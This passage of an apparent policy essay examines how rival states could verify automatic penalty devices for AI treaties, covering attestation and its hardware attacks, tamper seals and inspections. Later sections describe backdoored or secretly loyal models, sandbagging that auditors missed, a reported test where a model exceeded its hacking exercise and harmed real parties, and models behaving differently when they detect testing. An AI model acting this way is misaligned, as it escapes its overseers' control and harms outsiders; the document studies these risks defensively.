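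These figures assume that the sensors fail independently. If there is also a 1% chance of a fault that affects all three, the chance of a false alarm under the two-sensor rule rises from 0.7% to 1.7%. In June 1980, several command centres displayed missiles that did not exist. All their figures had passed through the same minicomputer. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and showed no missiles. Two rival states could reduce the risk of a shared fault by using sensors from different suppliers, with separate power and communications.

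A delay gives people time to find a mistake, but it also gives a cheating owner time to benefit from the breach. Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before launching. The military could wait because it expected enough missiles to survive. Under the assumptions in one document that Podvig cites, only about 15% of mobile launchers would remain after an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets. A self-damaging device can likewise wait only if the stake will still matter to its owner afterwards. A two-week delay may do little harm if the breach is a training run that takes months. But a first strike could win a war in days, and the owner may then no longer need what it stands to lose.

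Graduated penalties limit the harm from acting on doubtful evidence. The Soviet warning system distinguished between a single target, a group of targets and a massive launch, and leaders might have treated one missile, or even one explosion, as an accident. A device could respond to a small or uncertain breach with a short lock, and destroy the stake only after a large and certain one. But owners could then cheat in small steps or keep the evidence ambiguous. If the penalty is proportional to the device's confidence that a breach has occurred, an owner who can keep that confidence at 20% risks only 11 of a stake of 55.

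Human reviewers can use knowledge that sensors don't provide. When a Soviet satellite system reported several American missiles in September 1983, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because a real attack would have involved many more. Podvig thinks accounts of this incident exaggerate the danger, because higher command centres would probably have recognised the error anyway. He also describes a malfunction in the mid-1970s that sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert, which only one obeyed.

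That record is reassuring about accidental war, but a penalty that most officers would refuse to carry out is a poor deterrent. Soviet operators doubted their warning systems because they knew how often the systems failed. An owner's officials would have the same reason to doubt an alarm from a self-damaging device, and would also badly want it to be false. The rival's officials might prefer to let the damage go ahead. Patell and Guest consider a halt option like the one in the Iran sanctions mechanism, where the UN Security Council could vote to stop an automatic penalty, but they leave open whether to include one. A state with a decisive advantage might use the option to escape punishment, but without it a false alarm could be disastrous.

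The device's default when the reviewers do nothing matters a great deal. If the device waits for a panel's approval, the owner can escape the penalty by delaying the panel, intimidating its members or keeping them from meeting. If the device goes ahead unless the panel stops it within three days, the owner has to persuade the panel that the alarm was false. Three days would be plenty of time to identify an error like the one in 1980, but perhaps not a carefully forged breach. If the device locks the stake during the review, the panel can take longer without letting a cheating owner keep using the stake.

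This arrangement suits a cap on computing power, because meters can supply most of the evidence and a breach takes time to produce an advantage. It suits a ban on first strikes much less well, because that ban needs the largest stake and allows the least time for review, even though deciding whether it was broken takes the most judgement.

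## What must each side inspect?

A trigger reassures nobody unless the rival can check that the owner has really installed it. Suppose state A has agreed to run one of its key data centres at no more than 100 megawatts. Meters on the supply lines send their readings to a small controller in a locked cabinet. If the average load over an hour exceeds 100 megawatts, the controller opens the breakers and the site loses power. State B's engineers now arrive to examine the device, and A's engineers will visit B in return. B needs to confirm that:

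1. the controller holds the program that the two states agreed on;
2. the controller actually runs that program;
3. the meters are genuine and measure all the power that the site uses;
4. the breakers cut off the chips that A has put at stake;
5. A has no override;
6. the site is worth as much to A as A says;
7. A has no equivalent data centre outside the deal;
8. all this will still be true after the engineers have gone home.

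### Checking the program

Engineers can read source code, but a controller runs the machine code that a compiler produces from it. A could show B harmless source code and install something else. Reproducible builds guard against this. Both states compile the same source code with the same tools and settings, using a process set up to produce bit-for-bit identical machine code. Each then calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the code changes. If the hash of the code in the controller matches the one B calculated at home, the controller holds the agreed program.

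This doesn't help if the compiler is corrupt, because both states will get the same corrupt result. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that inserted a back door into other programs and into new versions of itself, so that nobody could find it by reading source code. For a program of a few hundred lines, B's engineers could deal with this by reading the machine code as well. This would be slow, but they would have to do it only once.

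During a visit, the engineers can read the controller's memory with their own equipment. Between visits, they would need attestation, which is cryptographic evidence from a chip about which software it is running. It usually works like this:

1. B sends the chip a random number.
2. A protected part of the chip calculates the hash of the software that the chip has loaded.
3. It signs the hash and the random number with a secret key that never leaves the chip.
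4. B checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and the hash against its own.

The random number stops A from replaying an old answer. On current AI servers, the same method covers several chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which an outsider receives signed reports from both the main processor and the AI chips. The AI chips release the keys for an encrypted session only after those reports pass the check.

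Even when attestation works perfectly, it "proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct" (*AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026). If B's engineers missed a back door when they read the agreed program, attestation will still confirm that that program, including the back door, was loaded.

### Attestation when the owner holds the machine

Chip makers developed attestation largely for customers who rent computers from a cloud company. These customers don't want to trust the company's software, but they can usually assume that the company won't attack its own chips with laboratory equipment. *AMD SEV-SNP* makes that assumption explicit. The assumption doesn't hold between rival states, because the state that has the chip in its building also has the strongest motive to attack it.

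In 2025 researchers disclosed two practical attacks of this kind, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. Sakurai explains in *TEE Anchor* (2026) that both use a small piece of hardware placed between a server's processor and its memory. On some systems, the attacker can extract the key that signs the reports. A could then run any program while sending B validly signed reports that it was running the agreed one. A full repair would require changes to the processor's encryption hardware, and Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for them.

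Recent research only partly accounts for physical attacks. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) calls on designers to treat physical access as a threat. *PAL*M* (2026), which is about attesting the properties of large AI models, excludes both physical attacks and denial of service from its scope. For a self-damaging device, denial of service would include the owner switching it off.

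Sakurai's remedy is that the organisation guarding a machine issues a certificate for that particular chip. A customer can then tell whether a report comes from a well-guarded data centre or from an attacker's workshop. The scheme depends on the organisation's honesty, so a certificate from A would be worthless to B. A joint team could issue certificates for machines it had sealed itself, but B would then be relying on the seals.

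The longer record is mixed as well. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that became known in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies. It also notes that some products have improved. People used to break the start-up protection of iPhones routinely, but publicly known methods now work only on phones with software several years out of date. Attestation therefore seems useful as an easy daily check, as long as something else keeps A's engineers away from the chip.

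### Equipment that neither side trusts

If A supplies the meters and the controller, B will suspect that they give false readings. If B supplies them, A will suspect a hidden transmitter or, worse, a hidden way to cut the power. Nuclear inspectors have struggled with the same problem for decades. The inspector has to authenticate the equipment, which means establishing that it gives true readings. The host has to certify it. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) explains that this means establishing that the equipment is safe and doesn't store or transmit secrets.

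The hardest case is a warhead that its owner has promised to dismantle. The inspector wants proof that it is real, but the radiation measurements that could provide it would also reveal the warhead's design. The usual answer is an information barrier, a layer of electronics or software that takes in the full measurement and shows the inspector only a pass or a fail. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) points out that the choice of what to measure may itself be secret. Inspectors can avoid this problem by comparing the warhead with a reference warhead, but the comparison works only if the reference is genuine. They could take the reference from a deployed missile they pick at random.

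An information barrier protects the host's secrets, but the inspector has to trust the barrier. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that almost thirty years of work had not produced a widely accepted barrier, because it was so hard to show that a system had no hidden switches. The paper's prototype uses the 6502, a 1970s processor with about 4,200 transistors. A modern AI chip has millions of times as many, and they are far smaller, so the 6502 is much easier to examine. Its designers also had little reason to plant a back door, since they could not have expected anyone to use it to inspect warheads.

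In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) built a barrier without a processor. It uses about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors and single transistors, each large enough to X-ray or test on a bench. A beam of neutrons passes through the object, and the circuit counts only those that arrive within a time window agreed in advance. A row of lights displays the count. Only 15 components carry the raw signal, so the host has to check those most carefully.

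In a trial by Kowitt and colleagues, the system gave matching counts for separate measurements of highly enriched uranium, which stood in for a real warhead, and different counts for depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake. This shows that the circuit works, but it is weaker evidence that the system would catch a skilled cheat, who would choose a better imitation than a plate of depleted uranium. The team also acknowledges that somebody could swap a component during manufacture or shipping, and that they have not yet worked out how to check the detector, the cables or the power supply.

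This research is encouraging for the data-centre device, whose controller has an even simpler job. A 6502 could average some readings, compare the result with 100 and open a breaker. An information barrier would also protect A, because power readings taken a thousand times a second can leak the data that an AI chip is processing, according to Harack and colleagues. If the barrier shows B only whether the hourly average was above the cap, B learns almost nothing else. The advantage of a simple controller disappears if an AI model makes the decision, because the model needs modern chips and nobody can yet read its learned weights as an engineer reads code.

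### Building and sealing the device

The two states could build the controllers together. Harack and colleagues note that American and Soviet teams jointly created and tested verification equipment during the Cold War. A factory that makes older types of chip would suffice, so neither side would have to reveal its most advanced production methods.

Random selection gives each side further protection. Suppose the joint factory makes 21 identical controllers. A lottery picks one to install, and each side takes ten of the others home to dismantle. If A has secretly altered one controller, there is about a 5% chance that the lottery picks it and about a 48% chance that B dismantles it. If A alters two, its chance of getting one installed without B finding the other is still about 5%, but B's chance of finding at least one rises to about 74%. The same lottery protects A against tampering by B.

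This works only if dismantling reveals the tampering, as it probably would in a controller made of large, simple parts. Harack and colleagues are much less hopeful about AI chips. Each chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and the only known way to examine them all destroys the chip. There is also no known way to show that two chips are identical, so a clean sample doesn't prove that the rest are clean. And if one altered chip among 10,000 is enough to defeat the system, taking apart 1,000 of them gives only a 10% chance of finding it.

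Once the controller is in place, the engineers put it in a tamper-evident enclosure, which shows damage if anyone opens it. One very simple method is for an inspector to spread glitter in glue over a joint and photograph it. A cheat who breaks the joint then has to recreate a random pattern of thousands of specks to hide the break. But Harack and colleagues warn that both tamper-evident and tamper-resistant designs are very difficult to get right against a state with plenty of time and money. They suggest adding cameras and other sensors around the equipment, so that a cheat would have to deceive several systems at once. Most of these sensors would reveal nothing about the chips' work.

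B's engineers also need to test the meters. They could switch on a large heater of known power and check whether the readings rise by the right amount. They could also use differential fuzz testing, which means feeding many unusual inputs to two supposedly identical systems and looking for differences in the results. These tests find faults and crude tampering, but probably not a carefully hidden switch. If a secret 64-bit code made the meter report half the true load, trying every possible code at a billion a second would take nearly 600 years, so the engineers also have to take some of the meters apart.

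Even a genuine meter doesn't measure power that comes in by another route. Data centres usually have backup generators and batteries, so B has to trace every power source and confirm that each one runs through a meter and a breaker. This is easiest during construction. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit nuclear facilities while they are being built to check for hidden rooms or pipes, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres.

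To confirm that the breakers control the real stake, the engineers could cut the power to one hall at a time and check that the chips stop. They could also test whether the hall contains working AI chips and not empty boxes. They would ask A to run a calculation that could finish in the time allowed only with the number of chips the hall is supposed to hold, then see whether it stops when they cut the power.

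### Showing that there is no override

Showing that something exists is much easier than showing that it doesn't. A can prove that it has a breaker by opening the breaker. To prove that it has no override, A has to help B search everywhere an override could be. The override might be a password in the program, a cable that carries power around the breaker, or a radio receiver the size of a grain of rice. Harack and colleagues point out that such searches get harder as electronics get smaller.

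The best defence is to leave few places to search. The program should be short, and the controller should sit in a bare room with every cable in view. The engineers can also store the program in memory that nobody can rewrite. Neither side could then change it later, but correcting an error would require another joint visit.

On most computers, the manufacturer holds a key that lets it install new software. This override is easy to overlook because it is so common. If the manufacturer is in A's territory, A's government could order it to send the controller an "update" that stops it from ever opening the breakers. Baker and colleagues say that verifiers would need a secure way to cancel such keys. The two states could then require a key from each state for any change.

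Inspection cannot rule out brute force, because A's soldiers can always break down the door and bolt the breakers shut. But B can hope to establish that A has no secret way to disable the device, and that seals, cameras or a sudden loss of contact would reveal any other attempt.

### What the stake is worth, and what lies outside it

B's engineers can count the chips at the site and look up what similar ones cost. But A's leaders have an incentive to exaggerate what the site is worth to them. They might offer a site full of ageing chips, or one whose work they could easily move elsewhere. High electricity use shows that the chips are busy, but A could keep them busy with pointless calculations. Baker and colleagues suggest asking whether the declared work makes sense for its owner. For example, an AI company that claimed to spend a billion dollars' worth of computing on weather simulations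 would be suspicious.

Uncertainty about the value of the stake can prevent a deal. In the earlier example of a breach worth 50, with a 3% chance of a false alarm, any stake between about 54 and 67 would work. Suppose B can estimate the value of A's site only to within 20%. To be sure the site is worth at least 54, B needs an estimate of at least 67.5. If that estimate is right, the site is worth slightly more than A will agree to stake.

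The search for assets outside the deal is harder still, because it covers the whole country and perhaps others. B will want the search to include A's companies. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company's AI laboratory, as part of American state power.

Counting chips can at least limit what A could be hiding. If A is known to have bought 4 million AI chips and inspectors find 3.8 million, then no more than 200,000 of them can be at secret sites. That is still enough for a very large data centre, and the figure excludes any chips that A secretly made or smuggled in. Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of chips from the factory to destruction, which would work better for new chips than for the millions already in use.

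*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that the IAEA's original nuclear inspection system concentrated on facilities that states had declared. It repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite the inspections. Governments then gave the agency wider powers to visit suspect sites, and the stronger system has had no known major failure. That record is good, but the system has not been severely tested, since there have been only a few known attempts at serious cheating.

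People may be the best source of information about hidden data centres. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. Anyone working on a secret project of that size might reveal it. Baker and colleagues warn that this safeguard could weaken as AI takes over more of the work and projects need fewer people.

### Keeping watch

A clean inspection shows B only that the equipment was in order on the day of the visit. Chips later fail and technicians replace them, and each repair is a chance to alter the equipment. Inspectors therefore have to return after major repairs and at random times. Between visits, cameras, seals and regular attestation requests can show whether anyone has touched the equipment.

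Cold War treaties offer an extreme example of continuous monitoring. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describe how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years to check every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The three researchers took part in a two-day workshop in April 2026 that used the arms-control database of the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. They examined 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015.

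In treaties between two parties, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an international institution 47% of the time, and those institutions relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. Two rivals therefore normally inspect each other but don't normally use remote monitoring. A device that could fire at any hour would need remote monitoring more than most treaties did.

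B may also want the right to a challenge inspection, a visit to a site of its choice when it suspects cheating. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that states have tended not to use this right when a great power backed the suspect. They propose that unusual readings automatically trigger an inspection, so that no government has to make the accusation. Automatic inspections would suit a self-damaging device well, because a mistaken inspection does much less harm than a mistaken penalty. A would still want limits on where inspectors could go, since B could invent a suspicion to get into a military base.

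*Trust but Quantify*, by another group at the workshop (Wan, Miars and colleagues), scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for how thoroughly they checked compliance. The factors in the score included the number of checks, how far inspectors could go and whether inspections were automatic.

| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I (American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons) | 58.7 |
| New START (its successor) | 56.8 |
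| INF Treaty (American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles) | 53.7 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.8 |
| Open Skies (observation flights) | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but with large exceptions. Wan and colleagues think the political situation explains the scores better than the danger does. The superpowers accepted intrusive inspection because both wanted it equally and could insist on it. If so, two states at a similar level in AI could probably agree on thorough mutual inspection, but a state that was pulling ahead might refuse, even though its promise most needs support. The evidence for this explanation is thin. The score doesn't measure political symmetry, Wan and colleagues chose the weights used to calculate it, and the Iran deal scored high although the other parties did not open their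 own nuclear programmes to Iran in return.

### How soon, and at what cost?

Several of these checks could begin now because they use meters, seals and people, but the checks on computing itself are further off. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and identified six largely separate ways to find out what a state is doing with its AI chips. Each could in principle be enough on its own if states developed it fully.

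| Method | How it works | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of what they have run | Early versions exist | Attackers can probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | Needs development | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters show whether power use fits the declared work | Needs development | Small violations may go unnoticed |
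| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Could start soon | A secret project may use only loyal staff |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Could start soon | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other | Already in use | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

Most of this effort goes toward checking rules about which models a state trains and how it uses them. Checking the cap on electricity takes much less effort, because nobody has to know what the chips are calculating. B would use the six methods mainly to look for secret data centres and to judge whether the site at stake was doing valuable work.

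The two main reports on the subject differ somewhat on timing. Harack and colleagues think states could design, build and install simple monitoring devices outside the chips in as little as several months, whereas new features inside the chips would take years to spread. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the technical methods until research has made substantial progress. The difference is smaller than it appears, because making a sensor is much quicker than learning to interpret its readings when the owner is trying to mislead inspectors.

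Costs vary widely with the method. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million insecure AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Adding a sensor to every chip would take millions of sensors. One sensor per server rack would be far cheaper, but the parties would have to accept larger errors. On-site inspection looks affordable. Baker's 2023 study estimated that the direct costs of inspecting large AI data centres would be similar to, or lower than, those that states already accept for nuclear energy. Research spending has been tiny by comparison. In 2024 one funder granted $4.1 million for work on the sealed chip enclosures that Petrie and colleagues proposed.

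### What inspectors could learn

Inspection can make a state easier to attack, a problem Harack and colleagues call the trade-off between transparency and security. One of their examples is Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security forces to attack his regime.

Some of this information is less sensitive than it seems. The location of a large data centre is hard to hide from satellites, so A reveals little by declaring it. States have also disclosed more sensitive locations. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

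The device itself creates a more unusual danger. To convince B that it works, A has to show B's engineers a machine that can shut down one of A's most important sites. They will learn where the meters are, how the controller decides and which cables carry its signals. This would help B set off a false alarm in a crisis, or disable the device and the site together at the start of a war. Inspection also creates a risk for B, because A's officials can watch what the inspectors examine and hide a bypass where they never look.

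A secret design would reassure nobody, so it is safer to assume that B knows everything about the device and to build it so that this knowledge is of little use. The controller should have no connection to any outside network, so that B cannot send a signal to it, or to many devices at once. B can keep some things secret, such as which sites it will visit next and how it looks for hidden ones. Baker and colleagues similarly recommend opening some methods to everyone's scrutiny and keeping others secret.

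For military sites, Harack and colleagues suggest putting the chips in containers. Inspectors would examine and seal a container, and the owner would then move it to an undisclosed location. A self-damaging device could be sealed inside with the chips, so B would know that it was still attached to them without knowing where to aim a missile. But the container would have to keep reporting that its seals were intact, and precise timestamps in those reports could help B locate it.

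States could make inspections easier before they negotiate. Harack and colleagues advise them to keep AI chips away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors see only what the agreement covers.

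## Can an AI model be trusted with the trigger?

A learned model could judge compliance with terms that no meter can measure, such as a ban on first strikes. But before two states connect their data centres to such a model, both need to know how it will behave. If the model runs in state A, A will worry that forged evidence could fool it into firing. State B will worry that A has trained it to overlook A's own breaches.

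### Why the weights do not reveal the behaviour

The controller in the 100-megawatt example makes a single comparison, and an engineer who reads its code can see everything it will do. A language model has no such code to read, because its behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers that an automatic training process adjusts gradually until the model gives better answers. Nobody chooses these numbers individually, and one rarely means anything on its own.

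An inspector who has the weights can calculate what the model will do with any one input, but there are far too many inputs to try them all. A 20-word message drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10⁸⁰ possible versions. The engineer with the short program doesn't have to try every meter reading, because the code clearly treats all readings above 100 alike. Nobody can yet tell from a model's weights which inputs it will treat alike. So attestation could confirm that A's device has loaded the weights that B examined, but B still wouldn't know what the model will do in a crisis.

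Leskelä compares the problem to reading a brain. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have mapped their connections. But *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* noted in 2020 that years of work had not explained most of what the worm does. A model is easier to study in some ways, because researchers can copy it, rerun it and record every step. They might also examine it one part at a time. Leskelä doubts this would be enough, since a capable system could use trustworthy-looking parts for a hidden purpose.

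In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant some behaviours that no inspector could feasibly detect. B therefore cannot expect a test to rule out tampering in every model A might hand over, though it may still catch tampering that is less well hidden.

### How well auditors find hidden objectives

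One way to test auditors is to hide something in a model and see whether they find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). A red team trained a language model to exploit known biases in its reward model, the system that scores its answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Teams of auditors who knew nothing about the objective then examined the model with behavioural tests, tools for studying its internal workings, and searches of its training data.

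Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, and the team that failed did not have the training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, points out that the successful teams relied heavily on samples of that data.

Four teams examining one model is a small sample, but the result suggests B should insist on seeing the training data as well as the weights. A could still withhold the documents that planted the behaviour. B's task would also be harder than the auditors', because the objective in the experiment affected many of the model's ordinary answers, whereas a model secretly loyal to A could behave perfectly until A broke the deal.

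Auditors did worse in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), where a red team trained some models to underperform on purpose. The auditors could not reliably tell these models from ordinary ones. Further training on correct answers brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. With a trigger, a false accusation could itself do harm, because it might end a deal that both sides were keeping.

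### Testing the model in simulated breaches

Each state could also test the other's model on thousands of invented cases, including breaches, innocent conduct and forged evidence, and count the mistakes. The states wouldn't need to understand the model's weights to do this, but they would need enough cases that look real.

A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute shows why one good result proves little. The institute gave Mythos 5, a model from Anthropic, a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access left on and the model's usual safeguards against hacking off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, a tester who ran the exercise only ten times would have about a 10% chance of seeing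 nothing wrong. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appears once in 1,000 runs, a tester would need about 3,000 runs.

It is easier to run 3,000 tests on a model than to make sure it behaves the same way outside them. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes replays of the scenario in which the institute told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. This did not make attacks less frequent, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. B would therefore learn little by asking A's model what it would do in a breach. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to a real target.

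A disloyal trigger could exploit that difference by firing in every drill and not firing in a real breach. To make drills harder to recognise, the two states could temporarily disconnect the breakers, in a way the model could not detect, and insert false readings into the live sensor data. Both sides would then have to confirm that the breakers had been reconnected. Even these drills would not expose a model that waited for a secret phrase known only to A.

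### What outside reviewers can conclude now

The closest existing equivalent to one state inspecting another's model is an outside review of an AI company's safety claims. In March 2026, METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's case that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. Its confidence was based partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A trigger would have no comparable record, because real breaches of a treaty between great powers would be rare.

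In October, METR published another review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models being misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to its training of the models to behave well. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

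This review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so it may understate what reviewers with more access could establish. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions before publication. However, the review's main reason for reassurance does not apply to a trigger, because a model may need great ability to cause a catastrophe by itself, while a trigger can break the deal just by failing to fire.

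The reviewers and the company were also mostly considering harmful aims that arise by accident during training, whereas B would most fear aims that A had deliberately engineered. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues at length that accidental harmful aims are unlikely, but gives less than a page to the risk that somebody engineered them. Anthropic also knows how it trained its models, while B would have to judge whether A's account of its training was true.

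More access would help, but rivals would find it hard to grant. METR had much greater access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence might have helped other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take much of the evidence on trust. In mutual inspection, the reviewer would be the competitor that a company or state most wants to hide such evidence from.

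### Training and guarding a model together

Two states that cannot audit each other's models might do better to train one together. They could agree on the data, code and settings, then train the model on machines that both guard. Both would keep complete logs. They would each audit the trained model using its training data, as the successful teams did in the experiment by Marks and colleagues. Both states would then install identical copies in their devices, so neither would depend on a model that only the other had built.

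Sabotage would still be possible. A's engineers might slip a few doctored documents among the billions that a large model learns from. Leskelä argues that when several parties of similar ability build a system together, each can be fairly confident that none of the others has secretly biased it. This argument is less reassuring when one state is well ahead, because its engineers may know methods that the other side's would not recognise. The states would also have to show each other how they train models. They could protect their best methods by training a weaker model, but it would probably be easier to fool.

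After training, the two states could hold the weights in joint custody, so that neither could run, copy or change them alone. For example, they could encrypt the weights and each keep half of the key. This would prevent either state from retraining the model in secret, or from trying millions of forged reports on a private copy until it found one that worked.

But a trigger has to keep running after its owner has turned against the deal. If every restart needed both halves of the key, A could disable the trigger by withholding its half. The two states could keep the running model in sealed equipment and require both halves only for copying or changing it. They would still need a rule for what the device does when the model is unavailable, just as they need one for when a sensor stops sending data.

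A more ambitious proposal is a neutral system that does more than judge evidence for one treaty, such as the central arbitrator in Leskelä's classification. Leskelä suggests that the parties might need it only during an unstable early period, until they had made the most valuable agreements. *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes two superintelligent systems that jointly supervise the building of a third. They would hand power to it in small steps until it could carry out their deal itself. Human governments would have trouble copying this, because it relies on the two systems' ability to understand what they are building.

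### How much assurance is enough?

Each of these answers needs a further check. If the states train a model together, someone has to check the data. If they use software to search the data, someone has to check the software, and if an AI system wrote that software, someone has to check the AI system. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* similarly argues that if an AI offers humans tools for testing its honesty, the humans cannot tell whether the tools work.

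One can reply that no agreement has ever rested on perfect verification. A deal needs only enough assurance to be better than having no deal. In the earlier game, a state gets *R* if both comply, *P* if there is no deal and *S* if it complies while its partner cheats. Let *g* be the probability that the partner's device is genuine and will keep the partner honest. If we leave out false alarms, joining and complying is better than staying out when

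*g* ≥ (*P* − *S*)/(*R* − *P* + *P* − *S*) = (*P* − *S*)/(*R* − *S*).

With payoffs of 3, 1 and 0, a one-third chance that the device is genuine is enough to justify complying. If complying alone were worth −5 instead of 0, the state would need to be 75% sure, and at −100 it would need to be about 98% sure.

These figures also show how sure the state must be of each check in a chain. Suppose the device is genuine only if five things are true, and the state is 95% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, it can be about 77% sure that all five are true, which is just enough if complying alone is worth −5. To be 98% sure of all five, it would have to be about 99.6% sure of each. The reply therefore works well for a modest cap but badly for a deal that could leave a deceived state at its rival's mercy, unless having no deal would be nearly as bad.

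A rival's honesty may also depend on how well the other side can inspect. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* illustrates this with a used car that is worth $10,000 to the buyer if it works and nothing if it doesn't. At a price of $8,000, the buyer should accept if the chance that it works is above 80%. But salesmen who can tell that a customer knows nothing about cars will bring out the broken ones. B cannot simply assume that four states in five would install an honest model, because A has more reason to plant a hidden loyalty if it knows that B's auditors would miss it. Imperfect inspection can support a deal, but only if it is good enough that A would expect to lose by cheating.

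### Checking actions instead of minds

An alternative is to leave the model's mind unexamined and control what it can do. A guard who searches everyone leaving a vault doesn't need to know which of them are thieves. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, propose a way to do this for AI agents that shop, book and pay for people who cannot inspect them. It works like this:

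1. The parties write a contract in a precise formal language. It contains clauses that must hold at every moment, a goal, a list of tools that the agent may use, and a description of everything that each tool might do.
2. They place the agent inside an "Airlock", a program whose code both sides can examine. The agent can affect the outside world only through the Airlock.
3. Each time the agent wants to use a tool, it supplies a mathematical proof that the clauses will still hold while the tool runs and afterwards.
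4. A small checker inside the Airlock examines the proof. If the proof is correct, the Airlock carries out the action. Otherwise nothing happens, and the agent learns why.
5. When the agent proves that it has reached the goal, the Airlock settles the contract, for example by releasing a payment. If time runs out first, the Airlock ends the contract and gives a refund.

The Airlock works out for itself what the agent has to prove. Let *C*(*s*) mean that the clauses hold when the world is in state *s*, and let *D*(*s*, *s*′) mean that the proposed action, starting from *s*, could lead to *s*′. For every state *s* that fits what the agent can see and already satisfies the clauses, the agent must prove that

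if *D*(*s*, *s*′), then *C*(*s*′)

for every possible *s*′. The proof must therefore cover every outcome that the tool's description allows, including the unlucky ones. The agent must also show that the description allows at least one outcome. Otherwise, an action that the description did not cover would pass automatically, since the rule would have nothing to test.

Finding such a proof may be hard, but checking it is easy, much as checking a solved puzzle is easier than solving it. The untrusted agent finds the proof, using any help available, and the trusted program only checks it.

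In the paper's main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange three nights in hotels and a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, send the family's passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The agency gets €300 when the work is complete. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the Airlock blocks the booking because the agent cannot prove that the hotel's rating is high enough. When the agent requests a rating, the hotel gets a 5, and a second request returns the same score. Later, an email tells the agent to send the passport to another address, and the Airlock blocks that too. It blocks both actions because no valid proof exists for either, without detecting the agency's greed or the trick in the email.

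Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the clauses hold even if the agent is malicious, and they had a computer check their formal results. But these guarantees rest on assumptions about everything around the agent. The parties still have to trust:

- the proof checker and the rest of the Airlock's software;
- the descriptions of what the tools might do;
- the outside services, such as a hotel that must honour a booking it has confirmed;
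- the contract itself, which might require a flight and a hotel but forget to require that their dates match.

The paper recommends recording who is responsible for each assumption and what evidence supports it, or that the parties have knowingly accepted the risk. It leaves three practical questions to later work: whether agents can find proofs in time, what resources that would take, and how often formal contracts match what people meant.

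### What this would settle for a self-damaging device

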